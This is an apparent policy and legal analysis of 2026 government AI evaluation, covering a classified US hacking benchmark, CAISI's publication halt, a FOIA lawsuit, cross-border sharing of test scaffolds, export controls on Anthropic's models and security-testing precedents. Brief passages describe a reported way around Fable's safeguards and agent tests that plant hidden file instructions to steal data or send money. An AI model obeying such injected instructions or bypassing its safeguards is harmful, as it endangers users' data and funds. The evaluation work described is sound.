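On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The process also sets a threshold for "covered frontier models", and the NSA's director decides which models meet it. The agencies can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

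The order gives no reason for classifying the process, but publishing the test could reveal intelligence about real intrusions or let developers train their models on it. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking the test for mistakes. If the NSA's scaffold cut off long replies, as OpenCode did, a dangerous model could stay below the threshold, and the developer might never see enough of the test to notice.

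The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, also questions whether the government has enough staff for the work, since the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has lost a third of its employees under Trump.

The order separately called for a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. That access is subject to intellectual property and nondisclosure requirements, and the order bars using this provision to create a mandatory licence. The provision refers only to access to models and doesn't mention scaffolds. Any terms on scaffolds would be in the framework, which officials finished around the end of July but didn't publish.

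According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only participating companies would see the details of the White House's AI framework. The White House held staff-level meetings with selected companies on August 4 to go over the text. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) cites other press reports that the framework covers only closed models and restricts the developer's employees from using a model during the government's review. If the reports about this restriction are accurate, the engineers who know best how to get good results from the model may be unable to help the government test it.

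Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Fortune, 2026). Five Democratic senators asked the administration in an August 3 letter for public standards and a way for companies to challenge decisions without exposing confidential business information (U.S. Senate, 2026). They also asked whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking, and accepted that some of the answers might need a classified annex. Their proposal is reasonable because the government can publish who decides, by what procedure and under what terms without publishing the test.

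### The order to stop publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the report, which relied on unnamed sources. The instruction came amid growing concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to continue testing models and working with other agencies.

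That concern could justify leaving dangerous details out of a report, but it is a weaker reason to stop all reports. Rivalry between agencies may also have played a part, as some officials thought the order gave work that CAISI was already doing to a new group. The White House said only that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda.

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected on June 26. In a letter to Cairncross and the White House's science adviser, Budd (2026) supported the NSA's role in securing critical systems but asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and alert American businesses to unsafe Chinese models. His office published the letter four days later in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

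### What the center has published since

On July 17, CAISI (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, meaning one that anyone can download. It judged the model's overall abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and its hacking abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The full report has 21 pages and includes an appendix on the evaluation set-up. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, is too broad in reporting that the center has stopped publishing its research, because the assessment came out about five weeks after the reported halt.

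A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers another Chinese model. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, with a limit of 100 million tokens. The most capable American models reached 28.5 steps, but the written findings don't name them. NIST's list of CAISI's work since then includes an assessment of a third Chinese model, GLM-5.3, and two guidance documents, one of which is the draft on uplift.

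The center has therefore resumed publishing, but selectively. NIST's list includes no new report devoted to an American model since June. That isn't much of a change, because few of the center's previous evaluations led to a public report, and its early reports on American models date from 2024. Voluntary agreements and commercial secrecy had probably kept most of the other evaluations private before the White House intervened. Chinese open-weight models are easier to write about, since the center can download them without signing an NDA.

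Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the commerce secretary in August that the latest assessments of Chinese models reportedly left out findings on propaganda and censorship (Khanna, 2026). The administration's own AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to study these subjects and publish evaluations "as appropriate". Developers' trade secrets would not explain the omission, since CAISI can produce such results by asking a downloaded model questions. Khanna also asked why officials had blocked the center's reports and why the center had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies.

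Britain was more open about American models in the same period. In an analysis published in July 2026, UK AISI named Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as showing some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. Security concerns evidently don't always require a government to hide which model it tested.

The center's partners can also publish. In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the center under a CRADA, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government chose the subject. Scale tested about 30 leading models. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%. Scale withholds the test data so that models can't learn the answers. This would be necessary even if there were no commercial or military secrets to protect.

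The Associated Press also reported that the center's officials had recently been asked by the White House to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or tone down findings to suit the industry. Others think closer ties could bring the center more attention and money. More money would help, since the center's budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of AISI's. Outsiders could judge between these views more easily if the center published its reports on American models, even with the dangerous details removed.

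### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

On August 7, Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, filed a FOIA request for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies. It sued four government bodies on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release models, and which customers get them first, without oversight from Congress or outside experts.

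The two sides narrowed the request in September. On October 30, the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that all 30 records it had found were exempt in full. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite an agreement in September, though that may have covered only which records the government would look for. The government's index of the records, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), contains:

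| Withheld records | Pages | Date (2026) | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the voluntary framework | 7 | July 31 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming trusted partners cleared for early access | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, and Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects. Exemption 5 covers certain internal government communications, including legal advice and discussions before a decision. The government cited Exemption 4, which covers commercial secrets, only for the messages about partners, so it didn't claim that the framework text contains any company's confidential information. If the framework has terms on borrowed scaffolds, the government is withholding them for its own reasons.

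The government's case for secrecy is strongest for the partners' names. It argues that the names come from confidential customer lists, which companies ordinarily keep private. A public list could also show hackers where to find powerful models before their release. However, the government helps select the partners under the June order, so a judge might see the final list as partly the government's own work rather than information obtained from a company.

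The claim that the framework is classified has a more obvious problem. Protect Democracy points out that the June order calls for classified benchmarking but doesn't provide for a classified framework. It also quotes a White House official who defended the secrecy in August by saying that officials needn't "broadcast" things just because they are unclassified. Under the general rules on classification, the government can classify a document after someone has requested it if a senior official directs a review of that particular document. So the text may have been unclassified in August and properly classified in October. The government warned in its letter of "grave damage" to national security, but officials had already discussed the framework with companies, and a judge may want to know why disclosing it to the public would be different.

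Exemption 5 has a similar weakness. Its protection for internal discussion doesn't normally cover a policy that the government has adopted and is using. Its separate protection for presidential communications can cover a final document, but in 2013 a federal judge in Washington refused to apply it to an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that the government had distributed widely. Exemption 5 fits the draft order better, because that document was a draft and included discussion with government lawyers.

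The government bases its Exemption 3 claim on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to share warnings about cyber threats. When Protect Democracy sued, the law was due to expire on September 30 unless Congress extended it. Expiry wouldn't matter much, because information the government had already obtained under the law would stay protected. It is less clear whether the law applies at all, because it protects descriptions of threats and of defences against them, and neither a customer list nor a set of rules for reviewing models obviously qualifies.

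Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims by November 6. A judge can read the records in private and order the government to release any part that isn't exempt. That could include the framework's terms on intellectual property and nondisclosure, even if everything about the hacking tests stayed secret.

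## Sharing tools and results across borders

An evaluator that wants to send a borrowed scaffold to another country's testers needs the owner's permission, and often approval from security and export officials. It also has to consider whether the recipient's disclosure law could make the material public. National institutes have mostly avoided these problems by sharing scores, public benchmarks and simple scaffolds written for the purpose. In 2026, the US government also twice restricted foreign evaluators' access to new models.

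### From an American evaluator to a British one

Suppose Larkfield has lent its scaffold to CAISSI, and CAISSI wants AISI to repeat the network test. AISI would need the scaffold and the simulated network, and would also want the transcripts and the original score of six flags in ten runs.

CAISSI's licence lets it run the scaffold but probably doesn't let it give copies to anyone else, so Larkfield would have to extend the licence to AISI. The extension should allow changes to the code, because AISI's engineers may need to connect the scaffold to their own systems.

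The NDA covers information as well as copies. If it lists only CAISI's employees and contractors as permitted recipients, CAISI can't describe the memory component to AISI over the phone. Larkfield could add AISI to the list or sign a separate NDA with AISI. American officials should get Larkfield's consent in writing, because the Trade Secrets Act has no general exception for disclosures to an ally.

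It might be simpler for Larkfield to send the scaffold directly to AISI, but CAISI would still have to supply the simulated network. If that network copies a classified intrusion, the agency that classified the details decides whether Britain can have them. The United States and Britain have exchanged classified information for decades, but AISI would need cleared staff and approved computers. If a third country supplied the original intelligence, it would normally have to agree to share it as well.

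The next step is export control, which depends mainly on what the scaffold does and who will receive it.

Finally, a British journalist could ask AISI for the material under the Freedom of Information Act. The exemption for information obtained in confidence would probably protect Larkfield's scaffold. Section 27 of the Act also covers confidential information from another state, subject to a public interest test, so CAISSI should state in writing that it is supplying the material in confidence. AISI's own score from the repeated test would have less protection, as with CAISSI's scores.

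| Step | Who decides | Scaffold | Transcript | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's licence | Larkfield | Needed | Needed for the system prompt | Not needed |
| Consent under the NDA | Larkfield | Needed | Needed | Needed if the NDA covers results |
| Release of classified material | The agency that classified it | Not needed | Needed if it reveals the real intrusion | Needed only if the score is classified |
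| Export licence | Usually the Commerce Department | Depends on its function | Possibly, if it contains a working attack | Not needed |
| Protection from disclosure in Britain | AISI, then the information regulator and courts | Strong | Strong for Larkfield's prompt | Weaker |

The rules differ for other pairs of countries. If AISI sent material to CAISI in confidence, American officials could classify it, which would exempt it from the US freedom of information law. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU with which it has an agreement guaranteeing adequate confidentiality. AISI isn't a regulator, so even with such an agreement, the AI Office might doubt that it could send AISI a developer's secrets.

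### Joint tests by the British and American institutes

In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research and access to models, according to AISI. IT Pro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards* reported that they also planned at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model. By the end of the year they had tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

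The institutes had the same models and covered many of the same subjects, including hacking, biology and software development, but each ran its own tests. For hacking, the American institute used 40 public challenges from Cybench, while the British institute used 47 challenges, many of them private. Both had trouble getting o1 to use tools properly, so they adjusted their agents' prompts and helped the agents recover from errors. They warned that a version of o1 better suited to using tools might score higher.

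The two institutes disagreed on whether o1 outperformed the best earlier model. o1 solved 45% of the American challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model. It solved 36% of the British institute's apprentice-level challenges, compared with 46% for the best earlier model. The institutes published these scores and described their methods, but they didn't release the private British tasks. Readers therefore couldn't tell how much of the disagreement came from the tasks, how much from the agents and how much from chance. Running two different tests is a good way to find something that one of them missed, but it doesn't show whether either result can be reproduced.

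UK AISI and CAISI shared more in their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. They published a single set of results from ten attempts at AISI's simulated company network and from ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks on flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of the ten attempts, while the best closed models had completed it six or seven times. In ExploitBench, it never gained full control of the target program, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

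The assessment gives the token limit but doesn't describe the scaffold. Another institute could download ExploitBench, and the model once Moonshot released it, but would have to guess how the evaluators had connected the two. No developer's trade secret obviously prevented them from publishing that information. The evaluators had also switched off the safeguards on the American models in the comparison, so an outsider with ordinary access couldn't repeat that part of the test.

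### The network's agent-testing exercise

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In 2025 it ran its third joint exercise, which tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) lists participants from every member except the US.

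Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. All the main tests used one simple scaffold, which let the model choose a tool or give a final answer and prompted it to plan before each action and reflect on earlier ones. The 158 tasks were split equally between fraud and leaks. Kenya wrote ten of them, and the rest came from public benchmarks. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests that led the agent to a file containing hidden instructions to steal data or send money to a stranger.

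The tools only simulated their effects, so a mistake couldn't hurt anyone. In some of the original benchmarks, a language model generated the tools' replies, which could change between runs. The network wrote fixed tools by hand instead, to compare agents fairly in nine languages. Translating the tools was harder than translating the tasks, because the participants had to decide which parts of the code to leave in English.

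Singapore ran the main tests for everyone with Moonshot, its testing software, while France and South Korea ran variations. The other participants analysed results in their own languages, using shared guides for judging the agents' behaviour. The exercise therefore didn't check whether each institute would get the same result on its own machines. Seah and colleagues describe the scaffold, task sources and scoring rules, but call the four models used as agents and judges only A, B, C and D, so an outsider could rebuild much of the test but couldn't repeat it exactly.

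This design needed very few permissions because nobody had to lend a valuable scaffold or use classified information. It also suited the purpose of the exercise, which was to improve testing methods and see whether agents behaved safely. Because the exercise didn't try to find the most a model could do, it provides little evidence about whether the institutes could share a scaffold like Larkfield's.

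Britain led the hacking part of the third joint testing exercise. The AI Office was one of three members that ran those tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The report on these tests separately analyses different prompts and bugs in the virtual machines used for testing. Differences in prompts or bugs like these could lead two institutes to get different scores even if they shared an entire scaffold.

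AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026. The guidance sets out some of what the network learned. It can help institutes record their settings in the same way, but it can't give them rights to a developer's code.

### Agreements between governments

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with organisations like AISI, and Britain has been making agreements with several of them. In May 2026, it signed a memorandum with Australia to do joint research and share information on AI capabilities, risks and testing methods (Australian Government, 2026).

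*Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei et al., 2026) describes Germany's June 8 decision to set up its own institute. Later that month, Germany and Britain issued a joint statement promising to share best practice, align research priorities and exchange knowledge and expertise (German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce, *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*). The statement doesn't mention scaffolds or confidential test results. It says that the cooperation reflects the EU AI Office's powers, so Germany's new institute presumably won't provide an indirect route to material that the AI Office obtained under the AI Act.

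Britain's renewed partnership with Canada, announced on October 13, is more specific. The two countries plan to share information on the risks and capabilities of the most advanced models, coordinate evaluations and explore staff exchanges, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Information on capabilities could include unpublished scores. To coordinate an evaluation, the two institutes would also have to decide which tasks and scaffold to use, which would determine whose permission they need.

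None of these agreements can release an institute from an NDA with a developer, because the developer isn't a party to them. An institute that expects to work with foreign partners should therefore name them as permitted recipients when it first negotiates with the developer. A developer is more likely to agree at that stage, when it wants the test to go ahead, than after a damaging result. Medicines regulators have formal arrangements for exchanging confidential inspection reports, but the published aims of the AI agreements are much more general.

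### How US export rules treat a scaffold

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Separate State Department rules on arms use the term "technical data" instead and could apply to a hacking tool built specifically for the military.

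Sending software abroad counts as an export, but most exports don't need a licence. The need for one depends on whether the software is on a control list, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. An ordinary coding scaffold could normally go to Britain without a licence. A hacking scaffold might need one, because the list includes software specially designed to create, control or deliver certain intrusion tools. Even then, an exception allows many exports to friendly countries without an individual licence. The rules continue to apply after delivery, so AISI might need to check them again before passing an American scaffold to France.

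Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing technology or source code to a foreign national also counts as exporting it to that person's home country, even if the release happens inside the United States. The rule doesn't apply to US permanent residents. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that it also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can't easily read.

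This distinction could affect staff exchanges. If a British engineer visiting CAISSI studied the source code of Larkfield's loop, that would be an export to Britain, but running a compiled copy on CAISSI's computer would not be. Many scaffolds are written in Python, which developers usually distribute as source code, so a visitor could often read them. A glance at a screen isn't necessarily a release, because BIS said in 2016 that briefly seeing an item may not reveal the technology in it.

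Published software mostly falls outside these regulations. Software counts as published if its owner makes it available to the public without restricting how people pass it on. Special rules apply to some encryption software. The open code of Codex and ARTEMIS should qualify. Claude Code probably doesn't, because Anthropic reserves the right to distribute it, even though anyone can install it. Larkfield's scaffold wouldn't qualify if Larkfield lent it to a few institutes under NDAs.

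Publishing a scaffold is the easiest way to free it from export control, but it also gives attackers access to it. That would be a serious objection if the scaffold made a model much better at breaking into networks. It hardly matters for a simple loop, since equally good ones are already public.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It was an "is informed" letter, which lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security privately tell one company that it needs a licence, without first making a public rule. Anthropic couldn't reliably separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it cut off access for everyone.

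Officials and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made the model usable as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a narrow technique that found a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic added that AISI had helped test the safeguards before launch, and that no tester had found a method that defeated them broadly.

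Relations between Anthropic and the government had been poor for weeks. ThreatBeat's *Cyber Briefing* (2026) summarises a Washington Post report in which unnamed officials said that Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get early access to Mythos. The officials said they later learned that about 50 more already had it, including a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of links to China. If this account is right, the government was worried about both who could use Mythos and the flaw in Fable.

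On June 26 the government partly eased its restrictions with a second letter, which allowed listed organisations to use Mythos 5 and covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Every organisation on the list was American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A British citizen could therefore use Mythos at a listed American company but not at AISI. On June 30 the government lifted the remaining controls on both models, and Fable became available to the public worldwide again the next day.

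### What counted as an export

The order's consequences for testing by foreign evaluators depend heavily on what the government was trying to control, because a closed model usually stays on the developer's servers during a test. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things it might have been trying to control: the model's weights, the dangerous content the model could produce, or any use of the model.

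| What the government controls | AISI sends requests to the model | A British employee of Anthropic handles the weights | CAISSI sends AISI a transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No licence | Licence needed | No licence |
| Dangerous outputs | Licence needed if the replies contain controlled information | Depends on what the employee sees | Licence needed if it contains controlled information |
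| Any access to the model | Licence needed | Licence needed | Probably no licence |

Weights fit the rules best because they are the technology itself. Outputs fit less well, but a working attack or a transcript of a successful break-in might count as information needed to use a controlled hacking tool. The June letter named the two models but no particular outputs, so it appears to cover access of any kind.

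The position that export controls already cover remote access is the hardest to defend. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of software on someone else's server as outside export control, provided that no code or technology was transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions, which remain on BIS's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

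The letter's legal grounds were a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation on military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Neither obviously explains why a civilian tester in London would need a licence.

The government could reply that access gives away part of the technology. A rival that asks enough questions can train its own model on the answers, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. *Harvard Law Review* answers that people can also reconstruct source code from object code with effort, yet the deemed export rule still excludes object code. This argument works well for a foreign national using Fable in California, but it is less helpful to AISI because sending object code to London is still an export. AISI's better argument is that Anthropic never sends the model to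 London in any form.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23 to have the order set aside. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide. A scaffold has much less protection than a model in this dispute, because nobody contests that an American developer is exporting its code when it sends a copy to a foreign institute, even if the export needs no licence.

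### Foreign evaluators' access since June

Britain asked for an exemption from the June order, but a source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The EU, which had just secured an offer of access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, lost it within days. Chatham House argues that shutting out allied institutes weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis.

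Lifting the order didn't restore the old arrangements. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on September 1 without first giving it to AISI for testing, although similar American organisations had access, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The EU's cybersecurity agency didn't have the model either, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

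Later that month, the White House asked developers to hold new models back from AISI, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which Anthropic and OpenAI had already launched on September 22. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official called it "our policy with every new frontier model", which might also explain what happened with Mythos 5.1. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

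That is a reasonable argument for a short delay if a model can find serious flaws in American networks, but it is less convincing once the public can use the model. The request also avoided the legal dispute over the June order, because there is no licensing decision to challenge when a company agrees to a request.

The administration reversed the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). But AISI's access now depends on Washington as well as on the companies. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years "unserious". That is a fair warning about closed American models, but it goes too far as a general claim, since AISI can test open models without anyone's permission and its tools are useful to other institutes.

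The EU may face a sharper conflict. The June order ended before the AI Office could demand access to models. If the US government issued another such order, a developer could face a European fine for refusing the AI Office access or American penalties for granting it. The AI Act has no specific exception for a foreign export ban, so the Commission would have to decide whether to fine a company for obeying its own government.

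## Precedents from security products

Testers of security products have faced most of the obstacles that AI evaluators now face, including licences that forbid publication, secret source code, and results that foreign governments have to take on trust. In 2020, six years before the US government restricted foreign testers' access to AI models, American trade sanctions almost stopped a British centre from examining Huawei's telecoms equipment. Security products are also fairly similar to agent scaffolds, since companies sell or lend both while keeping their workings secret.

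### Bans on publishing benchmarks

In 1982 David DeWitt, then an assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin, tested several databases with two colleagues and published the results, which showed that Oracle's was very slow. *DB Test Pioneer Makes History* (Dyck, 2002) quotes DeWitt as recalling that Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, called the department head and said, "You have to fire this guy"; the university did not fire DeWitt.

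Oracle responded by forbidding anyone to publish benchmarks of its databases, and most rivals copied the ban, which became known as the DeWitt clause. Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021) cites the clause as a main reason published comparisons often don't name the products. Readers then can't tell which product to avoid, and other teams can't repeat the test.

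In 2021, the data company Databricks dropped its ban on publishing tests of its product. But Dicken writes in *Transparency in benchmarking* that many cloud companies still restrict comparisons. A company that drops its ban alone lets rivals publish tests of its product but still can't publish tests of theirs. Some cloud companies avoid this by letting a rival publish only if the rival allows the same in return. AI developers could make that agreement with one another, but a public evaluator has no product for them to test in return.

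New York challenged one of these bans in court. Network Associates, which sold McAfee antivirus software, stated on its disks and download page that customers could not publish reviews or benchmark results without its consent. In 1999 an online magazine, Network World Fusion, reviewed the company's Gauntlet firewall, apparently after the company had refused permission. Gauntlet did badly, and the company complained, quoting the ban. The state's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, investigated, sued, and won in January 2003.

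The judgment, reproduced in FindLaw's *The People of the State of New York v. Network Associates, Inc*, was based on the wording of the ban. Network Associates had presented the ban as one of several "rules and regulations". The licence agreement in the box contained no such ban and claimed to be the entire contract, so a customer might conclude that some outside law prohibited reviews. The judge found this potentially deceptive and ordered the company to stop using the text. The company also had to give the attorney general 30 days' notice before adding any new restriction on publishing tests.

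Princeton CITP's *More on Court Tossing No-Reviews EULA Clause* notes that the judge also treated the ban as unenforceable but didn't explain why. A clear ban in a contract negotiated by both sides might therefore have been upheld. Larkfield's NDA is that kind of contract, and staff at a government institute would not mistake its terms for law.

Congress went further in 2016 with the Consumer Review Fairness Act, which voids contract terms that stop customers from publishing their assessments of a product. The Act covers only standard contracts that a company imposes without real negotiation, and it doesn't require companies to give up trade secrets. It could help a researcher who clicked "accept" on a public licence, but it wouldn't release an evaluator from a negotiated NDA.

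### CrowdStrike against NSS Labs

The new law soon came up in a dispute over a security test. NSS Labs, a company that tested security products, had a contract to test CrowdStrike's Falcon software privately. CrowdStrike considered the results inaccurate even after further testing. NSS then got access to Falcon through another company and tested it for a public report, which it planned to present at a large industry conference in February 2017. CrowdStrike sued four days before the conference began. Its standard terms barred outsiders from using Falcon and barred customers from doing "any competitive analysis".

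In *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.*, a judge in the US District Court for the District of Delaware refused to block NSS's report on Falcon, CrowdStrike's security product. The companies' private contract barred NSS from using confidential information in a public test, but the judge wasn't convinced that NSS had done so. NSS had used "black box" testing, attacking the product and recording its responses without looking inside, so the report didn't reveal how Falcon detected threats. The judge also thought that delay would hurt NSS more than publication would hurt CrowdStrike, because the public soon loses interest in results for old products and CrowdStrike could publicly dispute a wrong result.

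This was an early ruling on limited evidence, but its reasoning about trade secrets would apply well to an AI score such as six flags in ten runs, which reveals nothing about how Larkfield's memory component works. The reasoning wouldn't help an evaluator that wanted to publish a transcript containing the system prompt.

The ruling let NSS publish, but the test turned out to be faulty. According to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019), NSS withdrew the results and apologised as part of a confidential settlement. It admitted that the test was incomplete and that it hadn't properly configured Falcon with its preventive features switched on. SecurityWeek reported that CrowdStrike had contributed to the problem by suspending the account NSS was using. Because the settlement is confidential, outsiders can't tell how much the evidence persuaded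 NSS and how much it wanted to end the litigation.

In AI terms, NSS had under-elicited Falcon. In the private tests, CrowdStrike's engineers could have corrected the configuration, but NSS had promised to keep the results confidential. In the public test, NSS could publish the results, but it had no help from CrowdStrike and lost access partway through. An AI evaluator that borrows a scaffold needs the developer's help setting it up and the right to publish the score. It should get both in writing before the first run, when neither side knows whether the result will be embarrassing.

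NSS also objected to the industry's attempt to agree on testing methods. In 2018 it brought an antitrust suit against CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, accusing them of allowing only testers that followed the organisation's standard to test their products. NSS dropped the suit in 2019 without giving up the right to sue again (NSS Labs, 2019), but the company closed the following year. A shared standard can prevent mistakes like the one with Falcon's settings, but if the companies under test control it, they can also use it to exclude a tester they dislike. Governments should consider this risk if AI developers offer to write the rules for connecting their scaffolds to public tests.

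### The Huawei centre

Britain gave its testers much more access to Huawei's products than NSS had to Falcon. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in November 2010. Huawei owned it, but the government directed its work, first through GCHQ and later through GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The staff, who numbered 38 at the end of 2018, needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers. They could read Huawei's source code in a building that both the government and Huawei had approved for storing it.

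With this access, the centre completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British telecoms operators. But its staff couldn't show that the code they read was the code running in Britain's networks.

A compiler turns source code into a binary, or object code. Testers can check that a binary came from particular source code by compiling the code themselves and comparing the two binaries. This works best with a reproducible build, in which the same source code, tools and settings always produce the same binary, bit for bit. Testers calculate a hash, a short fingerprint, of each binary, and if the hashes match, the files are almost certainly identical. If the compiler inserts the time of day or a folder name into the binary, the hash will change even though the program works the same way.

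Because Huawei's build process was so complicated, the British began with a weaker test called binary equivalence, which required the two binaries to be equivalent but not identical. Even this proved too hard. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* describes build machines that still held files from earlier builds, and old compilers whose output could vary from one run to the next. Some components had the same version number but differed significantly. Huawei did produce a repeatable build of one broadband product, but no British operator could install it because it depended on versions of other software that didn't fit their networks.

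According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), eight product builds met the NCSC's requirements in 2020, and Huawei promised that every official release of its network products sold in Britain would do so from that December. British officials had first demanded proper records of versions and build tools in 2010.

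Larkfield's scaffold would probably arrive as readable Python, so the evaluator could more easily link the source code to the program. The evidence could still have the same gap. The test that captured six flags used a particular system prompt, particular versions of third-party software, and perhaps settings that the scaffold downloaded from Larkfield at startup. With the source code alone, the evaluator could study how the memory component chooses what to keep, but could not repeat the test. To repeat it, the evaluator should ask for the whole package that ran and record its hash so that a second team can confirm it has the same package.

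The centre was more successful at publishing its findings. Its oversight board had a senior Huawei executive as deputy chair, and its rules barred anyone from disclosing confidential information without the owner's consent. Yet the 2019 report stated that the NCSC was not confident Huawei could fix its problems. The board approved the report unanimously, and it had no secret annex. If members had disagreed, GCHQ would have made the final decision. METR had no such power when OpenAI reviewed its reports. The British government also had more leverage than METR, because it could tell operators to stop buying Huawei's equipment.

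Huawei's ownership of the centre became a problem when the United States tightened its sanctions in May 2020. The centre was legally part of Huawei UK, which was already on an American trade blacklist. The NCSC concluded that Huawei might no longer be able to send the centre affected products, designs or binaries. In November 2020 the centre moved to a separate company that wasn't on the list. By then the government had decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by the end of 2027, partly because the sanctions would make new equipment much harder to check. The oversight board's work has since ended, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

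### Common Criteria certificates

Common Criteria is an international standard for checking the security of products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. It is a useful model for AI institutes because governments accept one another's results without seeing the confidential evidence behind them.

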